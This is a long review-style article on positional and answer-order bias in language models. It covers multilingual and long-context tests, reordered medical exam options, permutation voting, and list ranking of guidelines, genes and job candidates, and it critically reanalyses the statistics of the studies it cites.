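To test other languages, Li and colleagues used 1,425 translated multiple-choice questions from MMLU per language and the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5.2's spread was 20.8 points in Chinese, but 3.6 in English and 4.1 in Spanish. Qwen3-32B's spread reached 29.5 points in Arabic but stayed below 4 in the other four languages. Qwen3-30B's reached 27.5 in Japanese. With this many questions, chance would produce a spread of a point or two.

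The spread doesn't consistently depend on model size or a language's similarity to English. DeepSeek-V4 had a spread of at most 3.4 points in any language, and in Arabic, Qwen3-1.7B had less than half the spread of the much larger Qwen3-32B. A model can also do badly with options and well with documents in the same language, as GPT-5.2 did in Chinese, where its spread in the document test was only 2.7 points. Li and colleagues list the small variety of prompts as a limitation, and different wording might well change the extreme values.

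The positions a model favors could also vary by language. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) tested two older models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 questions in each of five languages. They placed one relevant passage first, in the middle or last among random passages, and another model judged the answers. The table shows percent accuracy when the prompt contained no hints about relevance.

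| Language | Llama, first | Llama, middle | Llama, last | Qwen, first | Qwen, middle | Qwen, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Russian | 90.6 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| German | 71.9 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Hindi | 72.9 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Vietnamese | 73.7 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 70.0 |

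Llama did best with the passage first in every language, which supports Menschikov and colleagues' conclusion that positional bias depends more on the model than on the language. They also report that Qwen favors late positions, but the evidence is weaker. Qwen did clearly better with the passage last only in Hindi, and its advantage in English, Russian and German was about half a point. Llama's larger gaps in German, Hindi and Vietnamese may come from the questions, because the English and Russian questions came from different datasets.

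Giving the models a correct relevance score for each passage did not help. Llama's average accuracy over German, Hindi and Vietnamese fell from 68.7% to 61.9%, and Qwen's hardly changed.

The favored position can also depend on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs. But most models did best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence, apparently because they relied on repeated words and simple connectors around the gap.

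### Inputs that fill the context window

Twenty short documents total a few thousand tokens. An input of 4,000 tokens fills about 3% of a 128,000-token window, so a small spread on the document test doesn't show what happens when a user fills the window with a long record or a code repository.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured input length as a share of each model's window. They tested six open-weights models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and filled between 6% and 100% of the window with irrelevant text. They placed one of 400 short passages at the beginning, middle or end of the input. Each passage contained a few facts, such as that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. One yes-or-no question was about a stated fact, and another required the model to combine facts (is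 Samantha younger than Julian?).

The models did worst on facts in the middle when the input filled no more than about half the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy for facts at the beginning fell steeply, to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for facts at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on facts at the end, then the middle, then the beginning. Moving important material from the middle to the start of a prompt could therefore help in a short input but hurt in one that nearly fills the window.

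This shift may explain why some earlier tests with inputs around 100,000 tokens found no loss in the middle. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped pattern comes from training mostly on short texts. However, filling more of a given window also makes the input longer, so only comparing models with different windows can separate the effect of input length from the effect of how full the window is. The largest window in their tests was 128,000 tokens, which is half full at 64,000 tokens, while a million-token window is half full at 500,000. Cost also limits such tests, since running the whole set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo, with its 128,000-token window, cost about $10,000.

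Most of the bias seems to arise when a model looks for the facts, before it combines them. Llama-3.1-70B got 76% of the harder questions right when it had answered the matching simple question correctly, and 42% when it had not. Where the simple answer was correct, position had much less effect on accuracy on the harder question.

### Long inputs in models from 2026

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. They put a school math problem in the middle or at the end of the input and filled the rest with solved problems, unsolved problems or unrelated prose. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points.

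Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash showed the largest difference. Among solved problems at 64,000 tokens, it scored 96% when the target problem came last and 8% when it was in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 100% and 68% in the same positions. The scores of three other newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, differed by at most 4 points.

All four newer models lost accuracy when the question was placed in the middle of other unsolved problems, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. At 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 100% to 68% with thinking on. This conflicts with the idea that thinking makes a model nearly immune to positional bias. However, unlike the document test, this test moves the question itself, and a model given many unanswered questions may answer the wrong one.

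Models often seem to have answered a surrounding problem instead of the target. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better in the middle than at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. Of the older models, only Qwen2.5-7B had a clear drop in unrelated prose, about 30 points at the longest length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe their results better than positional sensitivity. If so, the practical risk is greatest for prompts that contain many similar requests, such as a batch of support tickets. Repeating the target problem at the end brought every model within 4 points of its end-position score at 8,000 tokens, but at 64,000 it did not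 fully close the gap for two of the four models tested.

Recent models can still show positional bias on long lists. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose steels to test from a complete list of candidates and picked almost none beyond the first 100. Splitting the list into small batches spread its choices much more evenly.

### What developers publish

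Developers' result tables often leave out these effects. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context benchmarks in the main tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which featured coding and agent tasks prominently, and found none of them. Agentpedia, a website that summarized the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5, reports that model's scores by input length. On a test that requires following links through a large graph, the model scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

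OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives only average scores by input length. In the test, the model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

A score of 100% rules out positional bias on that task, but even a slightly lower average can hide a part of the input where the model does poorly. Suppose the requested items are spread evenly over ten sections of the input. A model that averages 96.3% could score 100% in nine sections and only 63% in the tenth. A model that averages 73.8% could score 100% in seven sections, 38% in another and 0% in the remaining two.

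## The order of answer options in medical questions

Developers usually report a language model's medical knowledge as its score on multiple-choice exams. Most of this work uses MedQA, which has questions from the US medical licensing examination, and MedMCQA, which has questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Moving the correct option to a different position lowers accuracy on such questions only slightly for large recent models, but by several points for some small ones. MedGemma-4B reportedly changes 59.1% of its answers when the options are reordered, but this far more alarming result is probably an artifact of grading.

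### Letters and slots

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the preference for a letter from the preference for a position by changing the labels. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and computed the share that a model got right in each group. The standard deviation of these shares is near zero for a model with no preference.

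In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the letters, so that the labels might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Because each letter could appear in any slot, a preference for the first slot would spread evenly over the letters, and any remaining unevenness had to come from the letters themselves. In another experiment, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option, so it could favor a slot but not a letter. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU.

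| Labels | Standard deviation (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7 |

Almost all of this model's bias came from the letters. The same was true of most of the 20 models in the study, all of which are now old, but some, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still had a clear slot preference without the letters. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the unevenness, which could happen if the letter and slot preferences had partly canceled each other out.

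Zheng and colleagues treat the model's probability for a letter as the product of two parts:

$$P(\text{letter } i) \propto \text{prior}(i) \times \text{belief}(\text{option at } i)$$

The prior is the model's preference for a letter regardless of the option's content, and the belief is how likely the model finds the option at that letter. Unless the options are relabeled, the prior also includes any preference for a position in the list. Suppose a model's prior for A is twice its prior for D, and the correct option is at D. The model will answer correctly if its belief in the option at D is more than twice its belief in the option at A. If its belief in D is only 1.6 times as high, it will answer "A". A prior therefore changes answers mainly when the model is unsure.

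*Bits or permutations?* (2026), a paper on small models run on local hardware, cites two results that fit this account. In the first, across 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks, flip rate varied with accuracy and uncertainty, while the skew toward particular letters followed the estimated prior. In the second, Tamba tested four commercial models and detected positional bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models had too few doubtful answers for the bias to show.

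Results also depend on how the tester reads the model's answer. Many evaluation programs take the letter with the highest probability instead of having the model write an answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods and found that, when they disagreed, the written answers changed less when the options were reordered. But for MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that taking the most probable letter gave 51.8% accuracy, with each letter selected about as often as it was correct, while written answers gave 47.6% and favored A. The reason for the difference is unclear, because a model that must reply with one letter at temperature 0 should normally write the most probable one, and only 1.4% of answers were unreadable.

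### Forcing the correct answer to D

Early tests on medical questions found large position effects. In *Answer Positioning Biases in Large Language Model Responses to Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Gupta and Chong put the correct MedQA answer at A, B, C and D in turn, with 3,819 questions for each position. The position spread was 16.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 15.6 for GPT-4, and both did best at A. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the spreads to 5.5 and 2.9 points.

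Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested eleven newer models on 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. They asked each question in seven ways:

- in its standard form;
- with the correct option always at D;
- without letters;
- with Roman numerals for letters;
- with an instruction to pick the three wrong options;
- with "None of the provided options" in place of the correct option;
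- as an open question with no options.

ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven forms, and ReCon is the share for which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. GPT-5-mini, the best model, had 90.6% accuracy on the standard form but a ReAcc of 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%.

Such a drop gives little information about positional bias, since only one of the seven forms changes the order of the options. The table shows that form separately. All figures are percentages averaged over the three sources.

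| Model | Standard | Correct at D | Change | ReAcc | ReAcc without "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 90.1 | −0.5 | 58.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9 | 88.3 | −0.6 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1 | 86.4 | −0.7 | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.4 | 83.9 | +1.5 | 35.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 81.2 | −1.1 | 43.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.6 | 62.9 | −2.7 | 8.9 | 19.3 |
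| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 65.4 | 64.3 | −1.1 | 12.9 | 29.1 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 64.6 | 60.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 | 24.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2 | 64.4 | +0.2 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| MediPhi-3.8B (medical) | 62.6 | 57.9 | −4.7 | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 52.8 | −2.8 | 6.3 | 20.8 |

Moving the correct answer to D hardly affected the large models. If 10% of a model's answers change between right and wrong for reasons unrelated to position, chance produces a standard deviation of about 0.6 points in the third column of figures. The four small losses among large models could therefore be due to chance. If 25% of answers change, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points, so the losses of 4.5 and 4.7 points for MedGemma and MediPhi are real.

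Tamba's result suggests that high accuracy may hide some of the large models' bias, but probably not all of it. GPT-5-mini scored 82.5% on the standard MedMCQA questions and 81.4% when the correct option was at D. The standard score is well within the range where Tamba could detect bias.

Cocchieri and colleagues forced the correct answer only into position D, which they chose because it is the least common correct answer in MedQA and MedMCQA. Their test can therefore miss position bias. A model that did badly when the correct answer was at B and well when it was at C could have a sizable position spread and still score about the same at D as on the original mixture. They also did not combine the forced position with the forms that change or remove the letters, so the results cannot show whether an effect comes from the letter D or from the option's place in the list.

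Leaving out the "None" form raises ReAcc by 10 to 25 points, depending on the model. On that form, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to 64.1%. MedGemma's fell to 5.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it almost never chose "None". Recognizing that every listed answer is wrong is harder than finding the right one in a new place. Leaving out the form also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that medical training does not improve reliability, because all three medical models then have a higher ReAcc than the general models they come from, as Cocchieri and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. Results for the forced position alone show no consistent pattern. Med42 lost less than Llama-3-8B, but MedGemma and MediPhi lost more than Gemma and Phi.

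Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made exam questions harder without shuffling the options. They rewrote the questions so that a model had to list every correct statement, or replaced the correct option with one like "None". The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on English versions of the exams and 31 on Polish ones. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a study of epilepsy, also mistake harder questions for reordered ones when they cite these losses as evidence of option-order bias.

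### Reordering with frontier models

Microsoft researchers reported more worrying results for larger models. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 five-option questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. The researchers reordered the options and tested the models with and without the images.

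Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1% and OpenAI o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%. With images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. Gu and colleagues interpret the falls as a sign that the models rely on learned answer positions when they have no image, and say the rises may be random variation.

The same caution applies to the falls in accuracy. GPT-5 lost 10 correct answers out of 175 without images and gained 8 with them. If the new order makes no difference on average, and $d$ answers change between right and wrong, the net change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}$ questions. A loss of 10 is at least two standard deviations only if $d$ is 25 or less. A model that is mostly guessing would change many more answers than that. If it guessed independently each time with 35% accuracy, about 80 answers would change between right and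 wrong, and the standard deviation would be about 9 questions, or 5 percentage points.

Without images, every model that Gu and colleagues tested with reordered options was less accurate than with the original order, which is stronger evidence than a drop in one model. But the models all answered the same 175 questions, and models with similar training are likely to make similar guesses, so the results are not independent. The paper is also unclear about whether the correct option moved. In one place it describes randomly reordering the options, and in another, randomly reordering only the wrong ones.

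*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would favor option B when each question followed three solved examples whose correct answer was always B. It found little effect on 100 MedQA questions. The paper did not measure the effect of shuffling a question's options.

When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. Their accuracy in this condition was 1 to 10 points higher than with ordinary examples, whereas a bias toward B should have lowered it. Gemini's accuracy fell by 7 points when B was correct and rose by 10 when it was not. This is the reverse of the expected bias, but it may be due to chance because there were so few questions. However, when the prompt stated outright that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time.

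Smaller models may be more easily influenced by the prompt. Lasik and colleagues noticed that models tended to repeat a sample answer included in an earlier version of the prompt to show the format. When they removed it and restricted the output to valid answers, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 42.9% to 63.1%, while Qwen3.5-122B's stayed at about 75%. They made both changes together, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the sample answer alone.

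A larger test from outside medicine also found that option order had little effect on the accuracy of frontier models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared original and shuffled options on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school admission test. Shuffling changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. Gains and losses were about equal in the small models, and the paper concludes that these models were responding at random rather than to position. Equal gains and losses don't establish that, because a model can be sensitive to order without favoring any one position overall, as *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out.

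### MedGemma's flip rate

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma-4B on 4,183 MedMCQA questions, reordering the answer options in four ways. One of these swapped wrong options and left the correct one in place.

| Order | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6 | – |
| Random shuffle | 27.3 | 57.8 |
| Rotation by one place | 20.2 | 72.9 |
| Rotation by two places | 21.9 | 69.7 |
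| Wrong options swapped | 47.6 | 36.1 |

The four flip rates average 59.1%. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the answers to nearly three-quarters of questions depend more on position than on content, which they call unacceptable for clinical use.

An accuracy of 20.2% is hard to explain by a preference for some letters. With 4,183 questions, it is about seven standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that ignored the content and picked letters in MedGemma's usual proportions would score 24% or 25% after a rotation, so a model that scores 20% has to be avoiding the correct answer.

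A separate experiment in the same paper contradicts these figures. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked 1,000 MedMCQA questions with the answer options in four different orders and translated every answer back to the original letters before grading it. Mean accuracy was 45.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If that is the variation among the four orders, accuracy cannot have been below about 42% for any of them.

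Both results make sense if the first experiment compared the model's new letters with the old answer key. Suppose that a model picks the correct content 45% of the time under any order. After a rotation, the correct option always has a new letter, so the old key marks all of these answers wrong. In the other 55% of cases, the model picks one of three wrong options, and exactly one of the three now has the old correct letter. The old key marks about a third of these answers right:

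$$0.45 \times 0 + 0.55 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.18$$

After a random shuffle, the correct option keeps its letter a quarter of the time. The expected score is then

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.55 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.25.$$

These values, 18% and 25%, are close to the reported 20.2% and 21.9% for rotations and 27.3% for the shuffle. MedGemma's preference for A can explain the remaining gap for the shuffle. A random shuffle leaves no connection between the model's new letter and the old correct one, so how often they match depends only on how often the model chooses each letter and how often each was correct. MedGemma chose A, B, C and D for 45.9%, 22.1%, 17.8% and 14.2% of the original questions, and those letters were correct for 32.2%, 25.1%, 21.4% and 21.3%. Multiplying the two percentages for each letter and adding the products gives 27.2%.

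The swap of wrong options fits as well. It leaves the correct letter in place, so the old key still works, and accuracy did not change at all. (The paper's text gives a fall of 8.9% for this condition, but its table gives 0.0%.)

Even with correct grading, MedGemma could have had similar accuracies if it kept the same letter for each question when the options were reordered, for example because it had memorized the answer key. After a rotation, it would get every question it had previously answered correctly wrong and about a third of the others right by chance, for a score of 17.5%. But such a model would have done just as badly under the rearranged orders in the second experiment.

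The grading error is inferred from the published numbers, and one piece of evidence counts against it. In the paper's own example of a flip, the question about arteries in Kiesselbach's plexus, the second "B" is correctly marked wrong. But that example appears in a table and may not have gone through the program that graded 4,183 questions. The paper lists a public repository for the grading code, which would show whether the error occurred.

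If the flip rate also compares letters, it means almost the opposite of what was intended. A perfect model would change its letter every time the options rotate, so its flip rate would be 100%. MedGemma's 72.9% would mean that it repeated its letter on the other 27.1% of questions, where that letter now marks a different option. MedGemma would therefore have changed at least 27% of its answers after a rotation by one place, which is still a serious bias.

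Cocchieri and colleagues independently measured MedGemma-4B's accuracy on 1,000 MedMCQA questions and found that it fell from 57.8% to 52.2% when they moved the correct answer to D. They prompted the model to reason step by step, so the conditions differ, but a loss of under 6 points fits the second experiment much better than it fits a loss of 27 points.

### Better evidence of MedGemma's bias

The letters MedGemma chose on the original questions are better evidence because they didn't have to be converted from one option order to another. Option A was correct for 32.2% of the questions, but MedGemma chose it for 45.9% when asked directly, 52.3% when told to think step by step, and 76.0% when the prompt contained three solved examples. Its accuracy with the examples was 35.7%, only 3.5 percentage points higher than if it had always answered A.

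These percentages cannot show whether MedGemma favors the letter A or the first position. They also don't match the paper's summary score for positional bias, which is the average gap between the predicted and true shares of the four letters. For the prompt with examples, the percentages give a score of 0.22, but the paper reports 0.47. The excess of A answers is large under either figure, but its exact size is uncertain.

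### Permutation voting

Permutation voting reduces the effect of option order without changing the model. The tester asks the same question several times with the options in different orders, translates each answer letter back into the option it stood for, and takes the option with the most votes. The table shows an invented example with four options (w, x, y and z), where x is correct.

| Order (A to D) | Model's answer | Option chosen |
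|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | B | x |
| x, y, z, w | A | x |
| y, z, w, x | A | y |
| z, w, x, y | C | x |

The model's preference for A causes a wrong answer in the third order, but x still wins by three votes to one. A model that always answered "A" would give each option one vote, so the tester needs a rule for ties, such as passing the question to a person.

Rotations are a sensible choice of orders because each option appears exactly once under each letter. With four options, testing every rotation takes four runs, compared with 24 for every possible order. With five options, it takes five runs, compared with 120.

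Voting over four answer orders raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy to 49.0%, from a mean of 45.1% for the individual orders, but took four times as many runs. The gain over the exam's original order may be smaller, since MedGemma scored 47.6% with that order on the full set of questions. The original order helps a model that favors A, because A is the most common correct answer in MedMCQA. Voting also can't help on a question that the model gets right under only one order, and may turn that one correct answer into a wrong one.

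Disagreement between the orders can also warn that an answer may be wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that a clinical system could decline to answer when agreement across orders is low. On average, 70% of MedGemma's answers to a question agreed. The suggestion is plausible, but they do not report how accuracy varied with agreement, so we don't know how useful the warning is.

PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, needs fewer runs. It estimates the model's prior from a small sample of questions and uses it to correct the answers to the rest. The four rotations pair each letter with every option once, so when the tester averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the four runs, the belief part is the same for every letter and the differences between letters come from the prior. For the remaining questions, the tester divides each letter's probability by its prior. With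 1,000 four-option questions and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 1,150 runs (200 for the sample and 950 for the rest), compared with 4,000 for voting. But it requires the model's letter probabilities, which GPT-3.5-Turbo's service, for example, did not provide when the method appeared. It also assumes that the prior is about the same for all questions.

### From exams to clinical use

Doctors and patients rarely give a model four lettered options. A model's preference for certain letters can't affect its answer when there are no letters, so a position spread measured on exam questions does not predict how often the model will fail on a question typed into a chat window.

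The options also change how hard a question is, and the effect differs between models. In the tests by Cocchieri and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.8% when they removed the options, while MedGemma-4B's rose from 64.6% to 69.9%. Some of that rise may come from grading, since the second model that graded the answers could accept ones that matched none of the original options. Large models also get information from the options. GPT-5-mini chose the correct one 45.8% of the time when it saw the options without the question.

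Open questions have their own measurement problem, because the grader may accept wrong answers. In the study by Lasik and colleagues, the best model averaged 63.1% on open versions of the Polish exam questions, and MedGemma-27B averaged 43.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded these answers. In a check on 743 answers from other models, it accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220, so the true scores may be lower.

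Exam results are most relevant to clinical software that has a model choose from a fixed list. Yuan and colleagues studied such a task with seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model read a description of a seizure and estimated how likely the seizure was to have started in each of seven brain regions. The researchers combined five answers per description, either keeping the regions in the same order or changing the order each time. Both methods used five runs, so comparing them isolates the benefit of changing the order.

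The benefit was small and inconsistent. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects both missed and wrongly chosen regions and gives common regions more weight. Changing the order raised the score by 4.4 points for Mistral-7B and by about 1 point or less for three other models. The score fell by less than a point for two medical models and from 52.5 to 41.7 for Phi-4. A hospital would have to test permutation voting on its own model and task before using it for a list like this, because a gain on exam questions may not carry over.

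## Choosing between guidelines, genes or candidates in a list

Medical software can also use a model to choose between longer alternatives, such as two guideline excerpts, or to rank a list of genes or diagnoses. Order seems to influence these choices most when the model rates the alternatives about equally, which can happen even when the difference between them matters a great deal to the patient.

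### Authentic and sham guidelines

Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 invented hospital cases. Each case came with a clinical question and two guideline excerpts, one authentic and one sham, presented in random order and labeled "Tool A" and "Tool B". The models had to pick the more trustworthy excerpt.

The models chose the first excerpt in 72.65% of the 10,500 evaluations, ranging from 63.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 95.6% for GPT-4o mini. They correctly rejected the sham 36.7% of the time when it came first and 82.3% of the time when it came second. (The paper also gives a count of 7,839 first choices, which would be 74.7%, but the two accuracies fit the lower figure.)

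The study gave each model each pair in only one order, so it could not measure a flip rate, but the two accuracies still limit what that rate could be. Suppose a model responds to each pair in one of four fixed ways, and let $r$ be the percentage of cases in which it would choose the second excerpt in either order.

| Response under both orders | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the authentic excerpt | $36.7 - r$ |
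| Always the sham | $17.7 - r$ |
| Always the first excerpt | $45.6 + r$ |
| Always the second excerpt | $r$ |

No share can be negative, so $r$ is at most 17.7. The order therefore decided between 46% and 81% of the choices.

As with lettered exam options, the labels make it impossible to separate a preference for "A" from a preference for the first place. The order was random, so position carried no information about which option was the best match. Choosing the first result can be sensible when a search system has put the best match on top, and this kind of reason appeared in some models' explanations. Of the wrong choices, 17.6% had an explanation that cited position.

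### Long lists of genes and diagnoses

To diagnose a rare genetic disease, geneticists often have to find the one responsible gene in a list of candidates. In *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,353 solved cases. They put the causal gene in a randomly ordered list of 5, 25 or 50 genes from the same patient and asked the models to rank the genes based on the patient's symptoms.

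The paper is inconsistent about the effect of order. It reports that genes later in the prompt received lower rankings, but its conclusion is that later positions led to "higher prioritization" of the causal gene. The figure supports the first statement, showing a positive correlation between a gene's position in the prompt and its mean rank. Because rank 1 is the best, this means later genes did worse. The text does not give the size of the shift.

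Genes that did not cause the disease also ranked worse when they came later in the input. Most of them probably had little connection to the symptoms, so a model may have repeated them in the order it received them.

Neeley and colleagues then split the lists into random groups of five, had GPT-3.5 estimate each gene's probability within its group, and averaged the results over repeated groupings. This method found more of the causal genes, especially in longer lists. Part of the gain may come from easier comparisons in small groups rather than from the changes in order.

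The models in that study are now old, but the format is still in use. The pipeline in *An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026) lists one candidate gene per line and asks a model to rank them all. Its benchmark made only one call per region of the genome, so the results cannot show whether a different order would have changed the ranking.

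Models can favour early items more strongly when the list is longer. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, asked models to pick the one correct candidate from lists of 5 to 160, including diagnoses for patients from an intensive-care database. The correct diagnoses were spread evenly over the list, but with 160 candidates, three open-weights models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth. The preference remained when Lin and colleagues numbered the list backwards, so it came from the items' position rather than their number.

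Input length explains only part of the loss of accuracy on long lists. Adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the diagnosis task lowered the three models' accuracy by 3 to 8.5 points. Going from 5 to 160 candidates, which added about twice as much text, lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 85% to 9%. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, fell from 98.5% to 77.5%, and to 49% with 640 candidates.

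For Llama-3.1-8B, comparing candidates in small groups or combining answers from shuffled lists raised accuracy by about 20 points at 160 candidates.

### Separating order effects from preferences

When there is no correct answer, it is harder to tell whether an order effect does harm. A model that rates two job applicants equally has to break the tie somehow, but if it rates the second higher and still picks the first, the order has changed the decision.

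Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, distinguished robust preferences, "fragile" preferences and indifference by changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. They first showed a model a pair of options in both orders at temperature 0. If it picked the same option each time, they called the preference robust. If its choice changed with the order, they asked again many times at temperature 1, using each order equally often. They called the preference fragile if one option won more than half of these trials, and treated an even split as indifference.

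Their numerical example shows why this works. Suppose that being first adds 0.2 to an option's value. Option a is worth 5, and option b is worth either 5 or 5.1. At temperature 0 the model always picks whichever comes first, so the two cases look identical. Temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value, which gives these results:

| Value of b | a chosen when first | b chosen when first | b's share over both orders |
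|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (tie) | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 5.1 (b better) | 62.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

Yin and colleagues applied the method to wall colors for a child's room and to résumés for registered nurses, mechanical engineers, journalists and real estate agents. They tested three models on colors at four levels of quality. In 8 of the 12 cases, the model significantly preferred one color, although its choice at temperature 0 had depended on the order. Results for résumés were similar, and in one case a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

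These results also show that permutation voting misses a fragile preference between two options at temperature 0, because each option gets one vote and the result is a tie.

The direction of the bias depended on the quality of the options. Models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were weaker. For résumés, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku favored the first only at the highest of the four quality levels, and Llama 3 8B only at the highest two. When choosing among three weaker options, models sometimes favored the middle one. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with an implicit standard from their training data, but note that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle.

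The study cannot show how common order effects are, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs for which the choice changed with the order. GPT-4o mini wrote the résumés, and the three models that judged them are small and old. The main results also combine the four professions, so they don't show whether the pattern for nurses was typical.

### Uncertainty and close alternatives

Order should matter most when the alternatives are close, just as a model's preference for a particular answer letter changes its exam answers mainly when it is unsure. Buchanan and Foster (2026) found this pattern in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where twelve models chose between investments. Moving an option could change the value a model gave it, but the change visibly affected choices only when the model was nearly indifferent. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), where models chose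 between two conflicting descriptions of a task, order also mattered most when they had no strong preference for either form.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested the effect of uncertainty more directly in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. They gave five models 7,609 Italian questions, each with two possible answers. At first the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer. They then removed the passage, and finally replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose the designated answer when that answer came first than when it came second.

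| Model | With passage | Without passage | Both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.1 | 3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 1.1 | −12.4 | 41.7 |

The absolute size of the gap grew at each step for every model. Three levels without a numerical scale can't support Labruna and colleagues' description of this growth as exponential. The last column is the least realistic, since no choice was right and some models often failed to give a valid answer. Invalid answers also affect Llama's middle figure, because the model gave about 1,500 more of them when the wrong answer came first.

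Uncertainty doesn't determine which position a model favors. Phi-4-14B favored the second answer when the passage was missing and the first when both answers were wrong. All five models favored the second of two replies when asked which was more persuasive. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the weakest preference for the first guideline in the study by Omar and colleagues, but it leaned toward the second of two persuaders in *PerSo* (2026). In that study, 12 of 15 models were close to balanced.

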